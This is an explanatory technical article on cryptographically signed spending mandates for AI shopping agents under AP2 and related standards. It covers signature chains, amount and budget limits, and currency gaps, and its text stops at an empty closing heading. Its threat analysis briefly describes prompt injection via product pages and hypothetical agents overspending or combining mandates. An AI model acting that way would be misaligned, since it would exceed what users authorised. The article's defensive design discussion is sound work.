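# Signed spending authorisations for AI agents: amount caps, merchant allowlists and expiry

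## Why agent purchases need a signed authorisation

An AI shopping agent is a program that uses a large language model to search shops, fill a cart and pay on a person's behalf. A signed spending authorisation is a digital file stating what the agent may buy, how much it may spend, which merchants it may buy from and when the permission expires. A cryptographic signature on the file makes any later change detectable. Merchants and payment firms read the file with ordinary software and refuse purchases that fall outside its limits. Most of the vocabulary comes from the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open specification that Google announced in September 2025. AP2's term for the file is "mandate".

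The AP2 specification gives a typical instruction, "buy these shoes for me when the price drops below $100". The user gives this instruction in advance and may be asleep when the price falls. Without a signed mandate, the agent has only a stored card and the instruction in its prompt.

The stored card details don't include the $100 limit. A card number, expiry date and security code work at almost any online shop, for any goods and any amount the bank will approve. The bank's fraud software may stop an unusual purchase, and the credit limit caps the total loss, but neither is specific to the shoe purchase. If the agent pays $180 or buys two pairs, the bank sees a routine request from a valid card.

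A good model will usually respect the $100 limit in the prompt, but it processes that sentence along with everything else it reads, including product pages and messages from shops. It can overlook shipping costs, invent a detail, or follow a command planted in a product description (prompt injection). The sentence also never leaves the agent, so the shop and the bank cannot enforce the limit. In card payments today, merchants, issuers and networks do not routinely exchange what the consumer authorised an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). If the wrong shoes arrive, the user has no proof of the instruction, and it is unclear whether the user, the agent's developer, the merchant or the bank should bear the cost.

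### The parties to a purchase

AP2 divides the work among several roles. Any party that checks a mandate before acting on it is a verifier.

| Party | What it does | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| User | Sets the task and approves the mandate | The mandate's content, on screen |
| Shopping agent | Finds products, assembles the order, presents the mandates | Nothing that the other parties rely on |
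| Trusted surface | Shows the mandate to the user on a screen that no language model runs, and collects consent | The user's identity, for example by fingerprint |
| Merchant | Signs the cart it is willing to sell and delivers the goods | The mandate covering what the agent buys |
| Credential provider | Releases a means of payment; usually a wallet or payment firm | The mandate covering the payment |
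| Merchant payment processor | Collects the money for the merchant | That the means of payment belongs to this order |
| Network and issuer | Carry the card payment and approve or decline it; the issuer is the user's bank | The network may check the payment mandate; the issuer applies its own rules |

AP2 allows one company to fill several of these roles. The firm behind a shopping agent may also run the trusted surface inside its own app and act as credential provider, taking on the duties of each role. A check that looks independent on paper may then happen inside the company whose agent is being checked. The issuer still uses its own approval process, which AP2 neither defines nor changes.

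### Hashes, signatures and signed tokens

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short string of fixed length. The same data always gives the same string, and changing one character gives a completely different one. A hash can therefore stand for a whole shopping cart. If somebody changes one pair of shoes to two, the cart's new hash won't match the original.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and shares the public key. Software combines the private key with a document to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check whether the signature matches the document. If the agent changes $100 to $1,000 after the owner signs, the check fails. This depends on nobody being able to forge a signature or make two different documents produce the same hash. *Beyond the Mandate*, a security analysis of AP2 (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues,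 2026), lists both among its baseline assumptions.

A signed token contains named fields, such as an amount or a merchant, and a signature over them. AP2 uses a type called SD-JWT, where SD stands for selective disclosure. For some fields, the signed part contains only a hash. The holder gives each recipient the readable text of the fields it needs, and the recipient hashes that text and checks that the result matches the signed hash. A user who has approved five shoe shops doesn't have to tell each shop the names of the other four.

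A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed this exact text. It does not show whether the user read the text closely or whether the agent drafted it well.

### Open and closed mandates

AP2 splits the authorisation in two so that each firm sees roughly what it needs for its own job. The merchant receives a checkout mandate, which covers what the agent is buying. The credential provider, the network and the payment processor receive a payment mandate, which covers how much the user pays, to whom and with which card or account.

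Both kinds exist in an open and a closed form. An open mandate sets limits in advance without naming one final purchase, and each machine-checkable limit inside it is a constraint. A closed mandate authorises one specific purchase. With the user absent, the shoe purchase runs like this:

1. The agent turns the instruction into two drafts. The open checkout mandate lists the acceptable shoes, the quantity and the permitted shops. The open payment mandate sets the highest amount.
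2. The trusted surface displays both drafts. The user approves them, for instance with a fingerprint, and the surface signs them. Each contains the agent's public key, which ties its use to that agent.
3. The user leaves. Some days later the price falls to $94, the agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs the cart.
4. The agent writes a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate for that cart and signs both with its own key.
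5. The credential provider receives the open and closed payment mandates, confirms that $94 is within the limit, and releases a scoped payment token, a substitute for the card number that works only within set limits.
6. The merchant receives this token along with the open and closed checkout mandates, compares the cart with the list of acceptable shoes, and asks its processor for the money. Merchant and processor each return a signed receipt.

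When the user is present, the purchase doesn't use open mandates. The agent brings a finished cart to the trusted surface, where the user approves the closed mandates directly. Verifiers always receive closed mandates, but the signature they have to trust depends on whether the user was present. According to the specification, a traditional checkout page can often do the same job when the user is there to review the final cart. The case for mandates is therefore much stronger for purchases made while the user is absent.

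In AP2, "signed by the user" can mean that the signature comes from the user's own key. It can also come from a key belonging to the company behind the agent, provided that the verifier has that company on a list of trusted firms. The merchant then relies on the company's word that the user agreed.

### Why the checks run outside the language model

AP2 calls a party "agentic" if a language model handles its communication. The shopping agent is expected to be agentic, and merchants, processors and credential providers may be. The trusted surface must not be. A model in control of the approval screen could show the user one thing and submit another for signature.

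Every role, agentic or not, has to perform validation in deterministic code, which always gives the same answer for the same input. A shop may let a chatbot discuss discounts with the agent, but the code then checks the final price against the limit by comparing two numbers, so no wording in a product description can change the result. Anyone can repeat the comparison months later during a dispute.

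The AP2 specification requires signed authorisation because, once a role is agentic, "the Agent itself is a potential attacker". Even an agent that is not malicious poses this risk, because a language model acts on text from strangers. The merchant cannot tell whether a request came from the user's instruction, a misreading or a planted command. AP2 handles all of these cases the same way, by making whatever passes through the agent tamper-evident. The merchant signs the cart and the trusted surface signs the user's approval, so the agent cannot alter either without detection. AP2 considers ordinary web security sufficient where two parties communicate without a language model between them.

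The rule is limited because code can only check what somebody has written down as data. In another of AP2's examples, a user asks an agent to buy two concert tickets for no more than $1,000 and to "make sure we're close to the main stage". The spending limit can be written directly as data. But version 0.2 of the protocol defines only two kinds of constraint for checkout mandates, permitted merchants and permitted items, so the language model would first have to turn "close to the main stage" into a list of acceptable ticket types.

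AP2 requires the agent to repeat back its understanding of what to buy, and a merchant that doubts it can meet the request may ask the user to confirm. But the signature does not protect the catalogue data and messages that shape a mandate before anyone signs it. Aviv and colleagues conclude that valid signatures alone do not ensure that a purchase reflects what the user wanted.

### From Google's first version to the FIDO Alliance

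Google announced AP2 on 16 September 2025. Version 0.1 had three objects: an intent mandate for the user's conditions, a cart mandate for a finished cart, and a payment mandate for the payment side. This version dealt mainly with purchases where the user was present.

On 5 March 2026 Mastercard introduced Verifiable Intent, developed with Google. In *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Mastercard's chief digital officer, Fourez (2026), described it as a tamper-resistant record that links the cardholder's identity, the instructions to the agent and the resulting purchase. Mastercard published the specification as open source and planned to build it into Agent Pay, its programme for agent payments, in the following months. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* called it "another question entirely" whether one company's framework could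 become the industry standard.

In late April, Google and Mastercard contributed their designs, AP2 and Verifiable Intent, to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys, the cryptographic replacement for passwords. Members from Mastercard and Visa, its largest rival network, chair the group now working on agent payments, according to the FIDO Alliance. A separate group, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, works on how users delegate actions to agents securely. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, describes the two designs as complementary, because AP2 standardises how users define and communicate consent, while Verifiable Intent standardises how that consent serves as evidence. In practice the designs overlap, because AP2's mandates and receipts are also meant as evidence in disputes.

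Google released AP2 version 0.2 alongside the transfer. This version added support for purchases made while the user is absent and introduced the checkout and payment mandates, each in an open and a closed form. As of early December 2026, neither Google nor the FIDO Alliance appears to have published a later version or a draft standard.

Many web pages and tutorials still use the older names. The open mandates roughly replaced the intent mandate, and the closed checkout mandate roughly replaced the cart mandate. "Payment mandate" is easy to misread because the name stayed the same while the object gained an open form. Research can be outdated too. Aviv and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found prompt-injection and replay attacks (the reuse of an old authorisation) against version 0.1, and version 0.2 addresses some of those weaknesses.

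### Live use in late 2026

In August 2026, Aviv and colleagues reported that no complete public deployment of AP2 was available, so they had to build a testbed to attack the protocol.

Three months later, on 17 November, Google made the task mode of its Gemini assistant free in six countries (Woodward, 2026, *Put Gemini to work for you*). Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* that further features, starting in the US, include payment through AP2 with tokenised cards, and that the app has more than a billion users a month. Users can set a hard spending cap in advance, and Gemini is designed to pause for confirmation before it clicks "Buy", according to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026).

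It is unclear how much of AP2 this launch uses. Newsroom America's summary does not specify which mandates Gemini presents, or whether the cap is a signed constraint that other firms verify or a setting inside Google's own software. The pause before "Buy" suggests that the user is present for purchases. Google has also said that it will next integrate the Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard for exchanging carts and orders that AP2 is designed to work with. A merchant can verify a checkout mandate only if it has already signed a cart, which an ordinary shop website does not do. The payment half of the protocol is therefore probably further along than the merchant half. Two days after the launch, Rao and AssembleDebug (2026) reported in *Google Wallet adds Agents for Gemini purchases, starting with US profiles* that users with a US payment profile can review their Gemini purchases on a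 new page in Google Wallet.

Agent purchases in general are further along than AP2. In *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, the payments commentator Birch (2026) reports that Visa announced live agent transactions in Europe in July with more than 30 issuers and merchants, and that Mastercard says it has enabled all its European issuers for Agent Pay. Meta's agent Muse reached 10 million US downloads in 40 days, with purchases averaging over $200. Birch welcomes the card networks' registers of approved agents but objects that registration does not, on its own, give a merchant portable and legally recognised proof of what the person behind the agent authorised. EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for chip cards, is working on part of that problem for card payments and has published a draft framework for comment. The framework would give the parties to a payment a way to find out what the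 consumer had authorised the agent to do, PYMNTS reported in early October.

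## How the signatures link the user, the agent and the purchase

An unattended purchase under AP2 produces five signed documents: two open mandates, the merchant's cart and two closed mandates. The shopping agent carries them between the other parties, and it is the party they trust least. The signatures stop the agent from editing a document, but it could still combine genuine documents from different purchases. To prevent this, the documents also contain public keys and hashes that tie them to one another.

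### The order of signing

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes a sequence in which the trusted surface signs the agent's drafts of the open mandates, the merchant signs the cart, and the agent signs the closed mandates. Because the agent writes the drafts, the main check on whether the limits match the request is the user reading the approval screen. Every later step preserves the approved text, including any mistake in it.

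The agent drafts the authorisation, so the user's review of the approval screen is the main check that its limits match the request. Every later step preserves the approved text, including any mistakes.

The agent's private key also needs protection from the language model, because a hijacked model with direct access to the key could sign several purchases under one permission. AP2's documentation suggests that the model call a tool, and that ordinary code check the proposed closed mandate before signing it.

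Oliver (2026), an engineer at Google, defines the chain format in *Delegate SD-JWT*. Each link contains a public key, and the matching private key must sign the next link. AP2 depends on this format, but it is still an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes most internet standards. The April version was due to expire on 23 October 2026 unless Oliver renewed it. That version also spells the type label for a delegated link in two ways, so software that compares labels exactly would treat them as different labels.

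### What each link prevents

The field `cnf`, short for "confirmation", holds the agent's public key. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires it in every open mandate, because an open mandate is not yet tied to one purchase. A verifier accepts a closed mandate only if it was signed with the matching private key. Without `cnf`, anyone with a copy of the open mandate, such as a merchant or a thief who broke into a merchant's systems, could write a closed mandate and spend up to the user's limit. The key identifies whoever controls its private half, not a particular language model, so a company can change the model behind its agent without invalidating old mandates.

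One agent key may appear in several open mandates, such as one for shoes up to $200 and one for a laptop up to $2,000. A closed payment mandate for $1,500 exceeds the first limit but not the second. The closed mandate's `sd_hash` field determines which limit applies, because it contains a hash of one particular open mandate. Without it, the agent's signature would match either open mandate, and whoever presented the documents could choose the one with the higher limit. Oliver warns of this mismatch where several chains share a key.

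Both closed mandates also contain the same hash of the merchant-signed cart, called `checkout_hash` in AP2's Checkout Mandate and `transaction_id` in its Payment Mandate. Without the hash in the payment mandate, permission to pay a shop $199 would cover any $199 order there. A dishonest shop could use that permission to charge for different goods, and an agent with a second open checkout mandate could use it to buy something else. Without the hash in the checkout mandate, the shop could later produce another cart at the same price, with no returns instead of the 30-day return period the agent had accepted.

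The last link joins the two open mandates before any cart exists. The open payment mandate contains a hash of the open checkout mandate in its `conditional_transaction_id` field. Suppose a user approves shoes for up to $200 and school books for up to $40 from the same shop. Without this link, the agent could use the shoe budget to pay $150 for the books.

In AP2, `conditional_transaction_id` is part of a constraint, and constraints are optional under the general rules. A payment mandate without it would therefore still be well formed, and few users would notice a missing hash on an approval screen.

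### A $200 permission and a $199 purchase

AP2 publishes a complete sample in which an agent buys a pair of gold sneakers on 28 April 2026. The table gives the first four characters of each hash.

| Document | Created (UTC) | Signed by | Terms | Linking values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout mandate | 02:12:37 | Agent provider | One pair of gold sneakers from Demo Merchant | `cnf`: agent's key |
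| Open payment mandate | 02:12:37 | Agent provider | At most 20000 cents, payable only to Demo Merchant | `cnf`: agent's key; `conditional_transaction_id`: FzLo |
| Cart | Not given | Merchant | One pair at $199, 30-day returns | Hash of the signed cart: NivW |
| Closed payment mandate | 02:12:50 | Agent | 19900 cents to Demo Merchant from a card ending in 4242 | `sd_hash`: uixo; `transaction_id`: NivW |
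| Closed checkout mandate | 02:12:56 | Agent | The signed cart | `sd_hash`: FzLo; `checkout_hash`: NivW |

The open mandates are valid for one hour. The agent signs the closed payment mandate 13 seconds into that hour, for one dollar less than the cap. NivW appears in both closed mandates, so the order and the payment refer to the same cart. The open payment mandate and the closed checkout mandate both contain FzLo, the hash of the open checkout mandate. Each closed mandate also names its intended recipient and includes a random value, which helps the recipient recognise a repeat.

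Suppose the agent tried to spend $299 instead. It could write 29900 into the closed payment mandate and sign it properly, but the credential provider would compare that number with the 20000 in the open mandate and refuse. If the agent changed 20000 to 30000 in the open mandate, the altered text would no longer match the hash in the signed part of the token. If it replaced that hash too, the provider's signature would no longer verify. The agent would need the provider's key to sign a new open mandate, so the cap also depends on keeping that key secure.

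### Whose key signs for the user

AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes two arrangements. In one, a bank, card network or other issuer gives the user a digital credential in advance. The credential contains a public key. The user's wallet holds the matching private key and uses it to sign the mandates. A verifier that trusts the issuer can follow the chain from the issuer to the user's key, then to the agent's key. The user can authorise many agents with one credential, and the merchant does not need a relationship with any of the companies behind those agents.

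AP2 gives the example of buying a $150 rabbit. The wallet reveals only three fields of the card credential: the last four digits, the card network and an identifier. The agent's request to the wallet contains the text for the confirmation screen and, separately, the mandates to sign. The wallet has to make sure the two match, because otherwise the user could see $150 on screen and sign for a different amount.

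In the other arrangement, the company behind the agent shows the mandates in its own app and signs them with a company key. The $200 sample works this way, as its key label, `agent-provider-key-1`, indicates. Such a service is easier to launch because users don't need a credential in advance, but every merchant and payment firm must decide whether to trust each agent company. AP2 requires the company to keep the key where the agent can't access it and to prevent the agent from using it without the trusted surface.

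A signature from the user's key shows that a device with a key issued to this customer signed the text. The verifier still relies on the issuer to ensure that the wallet displayed the text and obtained consent first. A signature from the company's key shows only that the company signed. UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension*, which sets out how the Universal Commerce Protocol carries mandates, acknowledges that the merchant is trusting the platform's signature to imply consent. If the user later denies approving a purchase, the main evidence of approval comes from the company whose agent made the purchase.

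A thief can do more damage with the company's key than with one user's key, because the company's key can sign mandates in the name of any customer. The arrangements can overlap, since AP2 lets an agent company issue user credentials itself. AP2 also mentions directly trusted user keys, such as passkeys, as another possible model.

### Verifiable Intent's three layers

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), an overview of draft version 0.1, describes a related format that uses the user's own key in every purchase and arranges the signatures in layers.

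| Layer | Signed by | Contents | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credential provider | Identity details such as an email address, the card's last four digits, the public key of the user's device | About one year |
| 2, user present | User's device key | The final cart and payment | About 15 minutes |
| 2, user absent | User's device key | The limits and the agent's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
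| 3, user absent only | Agent's key | The final payment, for the card network, and the final cart, for the merchant | About 5 minutes |

When the user is present, layer 2 contains no agent key. The agent can forward the approval but cannot sign anything under it, so a request like "Buy these 3 tennis balls for $5.99" needs only two layers. A request for a racket and some balls under $300 leaves the choice to the agent and needs all three layers. Both mandates in layer 2 must then contain the same agent key, because otherwise one agent could arrange the order and another could spend the money.

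Layer 3 is split into two documents so that the card network doesn't need the shopping list and the merchant doesn't need the payment details. Both contain the hash of the cart, as AP2's closed mandates do. An AP2 chain that starts from a user credential has almost the same structure, with the credential as layer 1, the open mandates as layer 2 and the closed mandates as layer 3. Verifiable Intent's overview has no equivalent of AP2's company-signed mandates.

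The link to a person depends on how the user is checked when the device key signs. According to the FIDO Alliance, the consumer must complete a biometric step before the agent can make a purchase. This step links a person to the permission, but not to the final choice of goods. Fourez expects merchants to use the record to judge whether an autonomous purchase needs further confirmation from the user.

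### Hiding fields without weakening the limits

Both formats use SD-JWT, a token format from the IETF. In the $200 sample, the open payment mandate's list of permitted payees contains a hash instead of the shop's name. The readable entry is sent separately and consists of a random string, called a salt, followed by the shop's name and web address.

The salt stops recipients from guessing the hidden entries. Without it, a merchant could hash its competitors' names and find out which ones the user had also approved. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* requires every salt to be random enough to defeat such guesses.

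An agent must not be able to loosen a mandate by hiding parts of it. If it hides an entry in the list of permitted shops, it only loses the use of that shop, because the merchant counts only the entries it can read. Hiding the spending cap would be dangerous, because the agent could then spend more than the user allowed. In the sample, the cap and the other constraints are in one block of text, so the agent has to reveal them together.

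Selective disclosure complicates the link between the open mandates. In the sample, FzLo is a hash of the open checkout mandate together with all its readable entries. That works because the sample has one shop and one product, and the agent reveals both. If the user had approved five shops and the agent revealed one, the merchant would calculate a different hash. AP2 describes `conditional_transaction_id` only as a "digest of the associated Open Checkout Mandate", so it is unclear how a merchant should reproduce it from a partly hidden mandate. Two companies that calculated it differently would reject each other's valid mandates.

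The hash of the cart needs protection from guessing too. The credential provider sees this hash, `transaction_id`, but usually not the cart, so a user can buy medicine without telling the provider which medicine. The hash covers the cart and the merchant's signature on it. The provider cannot produce that signature, but it could fill the same cart at the same shop and ask for a signed copy. With a deterministic scheme such as Ed25519, the same key and the same text always give the same signature, and therefore the same hash. By repeating this for many products, the provider could build a table of hashes and look up its customers' purchases.

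AP2 therefore requires a randomised signature on the cart and gives ECDSA as an example. ECDSA uses a secret number for each signature, and if that number is random, two signatures on the same cart will differ. The rule is imprecise because some ECDSA software derives the number from the key and the text, so its signatures are also repeatable.

The UCP specification points out an inconsistency in AP2 0.2. The main AP2 specification prohibits deterministic signature schemes, while the security guidance allows any scheme if the cart contains enough randomness. Each UCP cart has its own session identifier, so two otherwise identical carts contain different text. The UCP specification therefore argues that Ed25519, which is deterministic, would be safe under the security guidance. The guidance seems the better rule because it addresses what an outsider can guess, whichever algorithm the merchant's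 software uses. An open issue in the AP2 project proposes adopting it throughout.

### Authority that can only shrink

The agent's closed mandate should never permit more than the user's open mandate. This principle comes from capability systems, in which a program proves its right to do something by presenting an unforgeable token and can pass on a weaker version. A well-known design is the macaroon, which Birgisson, Politz and colleagues described in *Macaroons* (2014).

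A macaroon starts with an identifier and a tag that a service computes with a secret key. HMAC, the function that computes the tag, is a hash that depends on a key. Anyone who holds the macaroon can add a condition by using the current tag as the key for the next one:

```
tag 0 = HMAC(secret key, identifier)
tag 1 = HMAC(tag 0, "total at most 200 dollars")
tag 2 = HMAC(tag 1, "payee is Demo Merchant")
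```

The holder passes on the identifier, the conditions and only the latest tag. A recipient with tag 2 can calculate tag 3 and so add another condition, but cannot work backwards to tag 1 and remove the merchant restriction. The service has the secret key, so it can recompute the whole sequence of tags. It allows a request only if every condition is true, so adding a condition can never permit more requests.

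AP2 pursues the same goal with mandates, which carry public-key signatures that any firm can check once it trusts the first key in the chain. Only a service with the secret key can check a macaroon, so macaroons would not suit a purchase that involves many independent shops and payment firms. Using a mandate also requires the agent's private key, whereas anyone who holds a basic macaroon can use it.

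Narrowing is less automatic in AP2, because the agent writes a new document instead of adding a condition to the old one. The signature does not prevent the agent from writing a larger amount, so the verifier has to check that the closed mandate leaves the open mandate's fixed values unchanged and satisfies every constraint. The verifier must also reject any constraint type it does not recognise, since ignoring a limit would have the same effect as deleting it.

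Verifiable Intent has the same rule on unknown limits. Borthwick and Msebenzi (2026) rely on it in *Verifiable Intent*, which proposes a family of limits that depend on outside conditions, such as whether a stock exchange is open or a wallet still holds enough money. Software that cannot evaluate such a limit has to refuse the mandate. This is safe, but new kinds of limit will cause refusals until most verifiers support them.

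The chain can in principle be longer. A travel agent program might pass part of its budget to a separate hotel-booking agent, and Oliver's format can add a link for this. AP2 0.2 doesn't cover such handovers. *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization*, a related draft by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), would extend OAuth, the standard behind many "allow this app to access your account" screens, to let a program pass some of its privileges to another program.

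### The signature algorithm and its replacement

All the AP2 samples use ES256, the format's label for ECDSA on the standard P-256 elliptic curve with SHA-256 as the hash function. Its security depends on the difficulty of working out a private key from the public key. An attacker who could do that for a trusted agent company could sign open mandates with any limit, and the hashes and signatures described above would all appear correct.

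Quantum computers are a known threat to this algorithm. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor described a method that a large enough quantum computer could use to recover such private keys. In August 2024 the US standards agency NIST published its first post-quantum standards, designed to withstand such attacks.

The existing kinds of mandate could use a signature algorithm other than ES256, since each signed token's header specifies its algorithm. The constraints would stay the same. But credential issuers, users' devices, agent companies, merchants and agents would all need new key pairs to sign with. Issuers would have to reissue user credentials, because each contains the user's public key. Some phones and security chips may not support the new algorithm, so users might need new hardware or a different way to store keys. Open mandates that specify an old agent key would have to expire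 or be signed again.

Verifiers would need new software and new lists of acceptable algorithms. UCP's current list for merchants' carts contains only three versions of ECDSA. A merchant publishes its labelled public keys in an online profile, so it could offer old and new keys side by side during the change. But verifiers would eventually have to refuse the old, weaker algorithm, because an attacker could use it to forge mandates for as long as they accepted it.

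Replacing P-256 signatures with post-quantum ones would also make mandates larger. A P-256 signature is 64 bytes long, while one from the smallest version of ML-DSA, a US post-quantum standard, is 2,420. In a chain from issuer to user to agent, the three signatures would grow from 192 bytes to 7,260 in total. ML-DSA's standard mode is randomised, so it fits AP2's rule for carts. A weakness in SHA-256 would require a separate change. The tokens also include the name of their hash function, but the merchant, the agent and the payment firms would all have to switch together for the linking values to match.

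Old mandates are harder to fix. Under the UCP specification, firms should store them as evidence of consent and verify them days or months later. If attackers learned to forge ES256 signatures, a stored mandate would no longer prove by itself that anyone had approved the purchase. A firm would also need reliable evidence that the mandate existed before forgery became possible, such as a timestamp that an independent service had signed with a stronger algorithm.

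## Amount limits: one payment and a running total

"Up to $200" on an approval screen could mean $200 per payment or $200 in total. AP2 has a separate constraint for each meaning, and another that limits how often the agent may pay.

| Limit | AP2 constraint | A payment passes if | What the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-payment cap | `payment.amount_range` | The currency matches and min ≤ amount ≤ max | The open and closed payment mandates |
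| Budget | `payment.budget` | All earlier amounts + this amount ≤ max | The mandates and a record of earlier amounts |
| Recurrence | `payment.agent_recurrence` | Enough time has passed since the last use, and the number of uses is within `max_occurrences` | The mandates and a record of earlier uses |

The per-payment cap is the easiest to check. In the sneaker example, the credential provider compares 19900 with 20000, and both numbers are in signed documents that it already has. Any other firm with the same documents would get the same answer. The lower limit, `min`, is optional. An open mandate can also fix the exact amount, which the closed mandate must then repeat.

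A budget is harder to enforce than a limit on one payment because the mandate doesn't show how much the agent has already spent. Nobody can update the mandate with the new total after each purchase, since any change would invalidate the signature. The verifier therefore needs to keep its own running total, and AP2 requires it to add each approved amount.

The recurrence limit needs a record too. Its `frequency` field takes one of seven values, from `ON_DEMAND` and `DAILY` to `ANNUALLY`, and AP2's example allows 12 monthly payments. The rule requires `max_occurrences` to be greater than or equal to the "current occurrences", but doesn't specify whether that count includes the payment under review. If it doesn't, an agent that has already made 12 payments passes the check and can make a thirteenth. AP2 also doesn't define whether a month is 30 days or a calendar month. It measures the gap from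 the last time the agent presented a mandate, so a declined attempt might use up that month's payment.

The limits can be combined. A cap of $100 per payment with 12 uses permits at most $1,200 in total. If the same cap is set with `ON_DEMAND` use, no maximum number of uses and no budget, there is no limit on the total, and the agent can keep making $100 payments until the mandate expires.

Some ordinary instructions don't fit these fields. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of an agent that may spend $300 a month on groceries. Its fourth purchase takes the month's total over the limit, although the card is valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. AP2's budget has no monthly reset, so a $300 budget would have to last for the life of the mandate. A $300 cap with monthly recurrence would allow only one shopping trip a month. The closest match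 is probably a new mandate each month, with a $300 budget and a `payment.execution_date` constraint limiting it to that month.

### How a $1,000 budget can yield $1,200

Suppose a user approves a $1,000 budget for use on demand and lets the agent pay with either a card from provider A or a bank account from provider B. AP2 permits this mix, and its example of allowed payment instruments lists a card and an account on UPI, India's instant payment system. Each provider keeps an accurate record of the payments it has approved.

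| Payment | Provider | Total that the provider calculates | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $350 | A | $350 | $350 |
| $400 | B | $400 | $750 |
| $250 | A | $600 | $1,000 |
| $200 | B | $600 | $1,200 |

Provider B should have refused the last payment, but it had a record of only its own earlier $400. At worst, each provider could approve the full $1,000, so the possible overspend grows with the number of providers.

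A single provider can make the same mistake if it runs several servers. Two requests for $600 may arrive together, and both servers may read a total of zero before either updates it. Kova Wallet, a wallet for AI agents, prevents this with its *SpendingLimitRule*, which adds the new amount to the total and then checks the limit, in one step that another payment can't interrupt.

### Who keeps the total

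AP2 requires the credential provider, and the card network if one is involved, to check every constraint in the payment mandate. It also requires somebody to update the running total, but it doesn't specify who is responsible for the combined figure or how two verifiers would share it.

A credential provider sees only payments from its own cards and accounts, so it can't keep a running total across providers. A network sees only payments on its own cards, and the merchant receives the checkout mandate, which contains no budget. Sharing payment receipts wouldn't solve this, because a receipt contains a status, a time, some reference numbers and a hash of the closed mandate, but no amount. If provider B received a copy of provider A's receipt, it still wouldn't know how much to add to the total.

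The shopping agent sees every payment, and under AP2 it should store the receipts and narrow its own use of the open mandate after each purchase. But AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, so the agent's own count cannot be the user's main protection. The company behind the agent could keep the total in ordinary code, out of the language model's reach, but other firms would still have to trust that company's figure.

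Verifiable Intent also has budget and recurrence constraints. A running total should be easier to track there, because each credential covers one card and the agent's final payment mandate goes to the card network. One network could therefore see every payment under the budget. Mastercard's overview doesn't explicitly make the network responsible for tracking the total, and it leaves the detailed constraint rules to a separate document.

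In September 2026, the card standards body EMVCo wrote that cumulative budgets and recurring purchases may need a shared "state" that persists across the companies involved. Its draft framework would keep that state in shared "Intent Services", which payment firms could use before, during and after a payment. EMVCo presents this as an addition to signed records such as Verifiable Intent, and PYMNTS notes that no company has to adopt it yet.

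Another protocol, MPCP, explicitly assigns the job of tracking spending to a "session authority". Under its *SignedBudgetAuthorization (SBA)*, the session authority issues payment authorisations only within the remaining budget, and the verifier checks only that each payment is no larger than the whole budget. Verifiers therefore don't need to share records, but they can't catch the session authority's mistakes. If it wrongly issued two $600 authorisations under a $1,000 budget, both would pass.

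AP2 users don't have to wait for a shared service. If the mandate lists a single card, one provider sees every payment. A user who wants two providers can sign a separate $500 mandate for each. The agent then can't move unused budget from one to the other, but the total stays within $1,000.

### Costs that change after approval

The per-payment cap applies to the whole payment, including tax and shipping. If a user asks for shoes under $100 and the agent finds a pair for $94, $6 of shipping and $8 of tax bring the payment to $108. The credential provider refuses it, although the user may have meant only the price of the shoes. AP2 0.2 has no separate constraint for the price of an item. The agent could ask for a cap of $115 to cover shipping and tax, but that cap would also permit a $105 pair with free shipping, which comes to about $114 with tax.

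Suppose the agent signs a closed mandate for a $50 restaurant bill, and the diner then adds a $10 tip. Even if the open mandate allows up to $80, the closed mandate authorises exactly $50. AP2 has no rule for tips. The safest approach is probably for the restaurant to sign a new bill for $60 and for the agent to sign a new closed mandate. Charging the $10 separately would count as a second payment, so it would need an open mandate that permits repeated use.

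Card payments often have two stages. The issuer first reserves the money (a hold), and the merchant collects it later (a capture). A shop might place a $200 hold for two items, find that one is out of stock and capture only $120. AP2's budget rule adds up the amounts in closed mandates, so it counts the full $200. The rule has no way to return the unused $80 to the budget.

Counting only captured money would be worse, because the agent could commit the same $200 to several shops while the holds were pending. A better record would count captured and reserved money, and release whatever the merchant doesn't collect. Dakota, a payments company, describes a similar method for scheduled payments in *Get a mandate's remaining budget (BETA)*. It subtracts from the budget the money already spent and the money set aside for payments that haven't gone out yet.

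The software developer goodmeta offers a verifier for AP2 mandates that approves an amount before the payment, and the merchant's software reports the result afterwards. In goodmeta's sample code, the report includes whether the payment succeeded but not the final amount, so it would not show that the shop had collected only $120.

AP2's formula doesn't subtract refunds from the running total. If an agent spends $400 of a $1,000 budget on a jacket and the user returns it, the agent can spend only another $600, even though the user has the money back. Subtracting refunds would fix this, but an agent could then move far more than $1,000 through the account by repeatedly buying and returning goods, so counting gross spending is more cautious. The larger risk is that providers treat refunds differently. One might restore the $400 while another doesn't, and they would then calculate different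 remaining budgets.

### Currency conversion

A per-payment cap in dollars rejects every payment in euros, even one worth far less than the cap, because AP2 requires the two currency codes to match. This rule avoids disputes over exchange rates, but it can block a purchase the user would have wanted.

Even when a payment is in the same currency as the cap, the cost to the user can vary. Suppose the cap is €100 and the user's card account is in dollars. A €100 payment passes, but at a rate of $1.10 per euro and with a 3% foreign transaction fee, the user pays $113.30, and the mandate doesn't limit that dollar amount.

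The budget rule is looser because its formula adds up amounts without requiring their currencies to match, even though the rule has a currency field. A carefully written verifier would not add euros to dollars, another might convert them at that day's rate, and a badly written one might add the raw numbers. Coinbase avoids this in its spending controls for agents by requiring developers to name one asset for any cumulative cap. However, a per-payment cap set for one asset leaves payments in every other asset uncapped.

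MPCP's session authority converts the budget into token units once, when it issues the authorisation. Verifiers can then compare amounts directly, without an exchange rate, but the limit's value in the user's own currency changes whenever the rate does.

### Daily allowances and split payments

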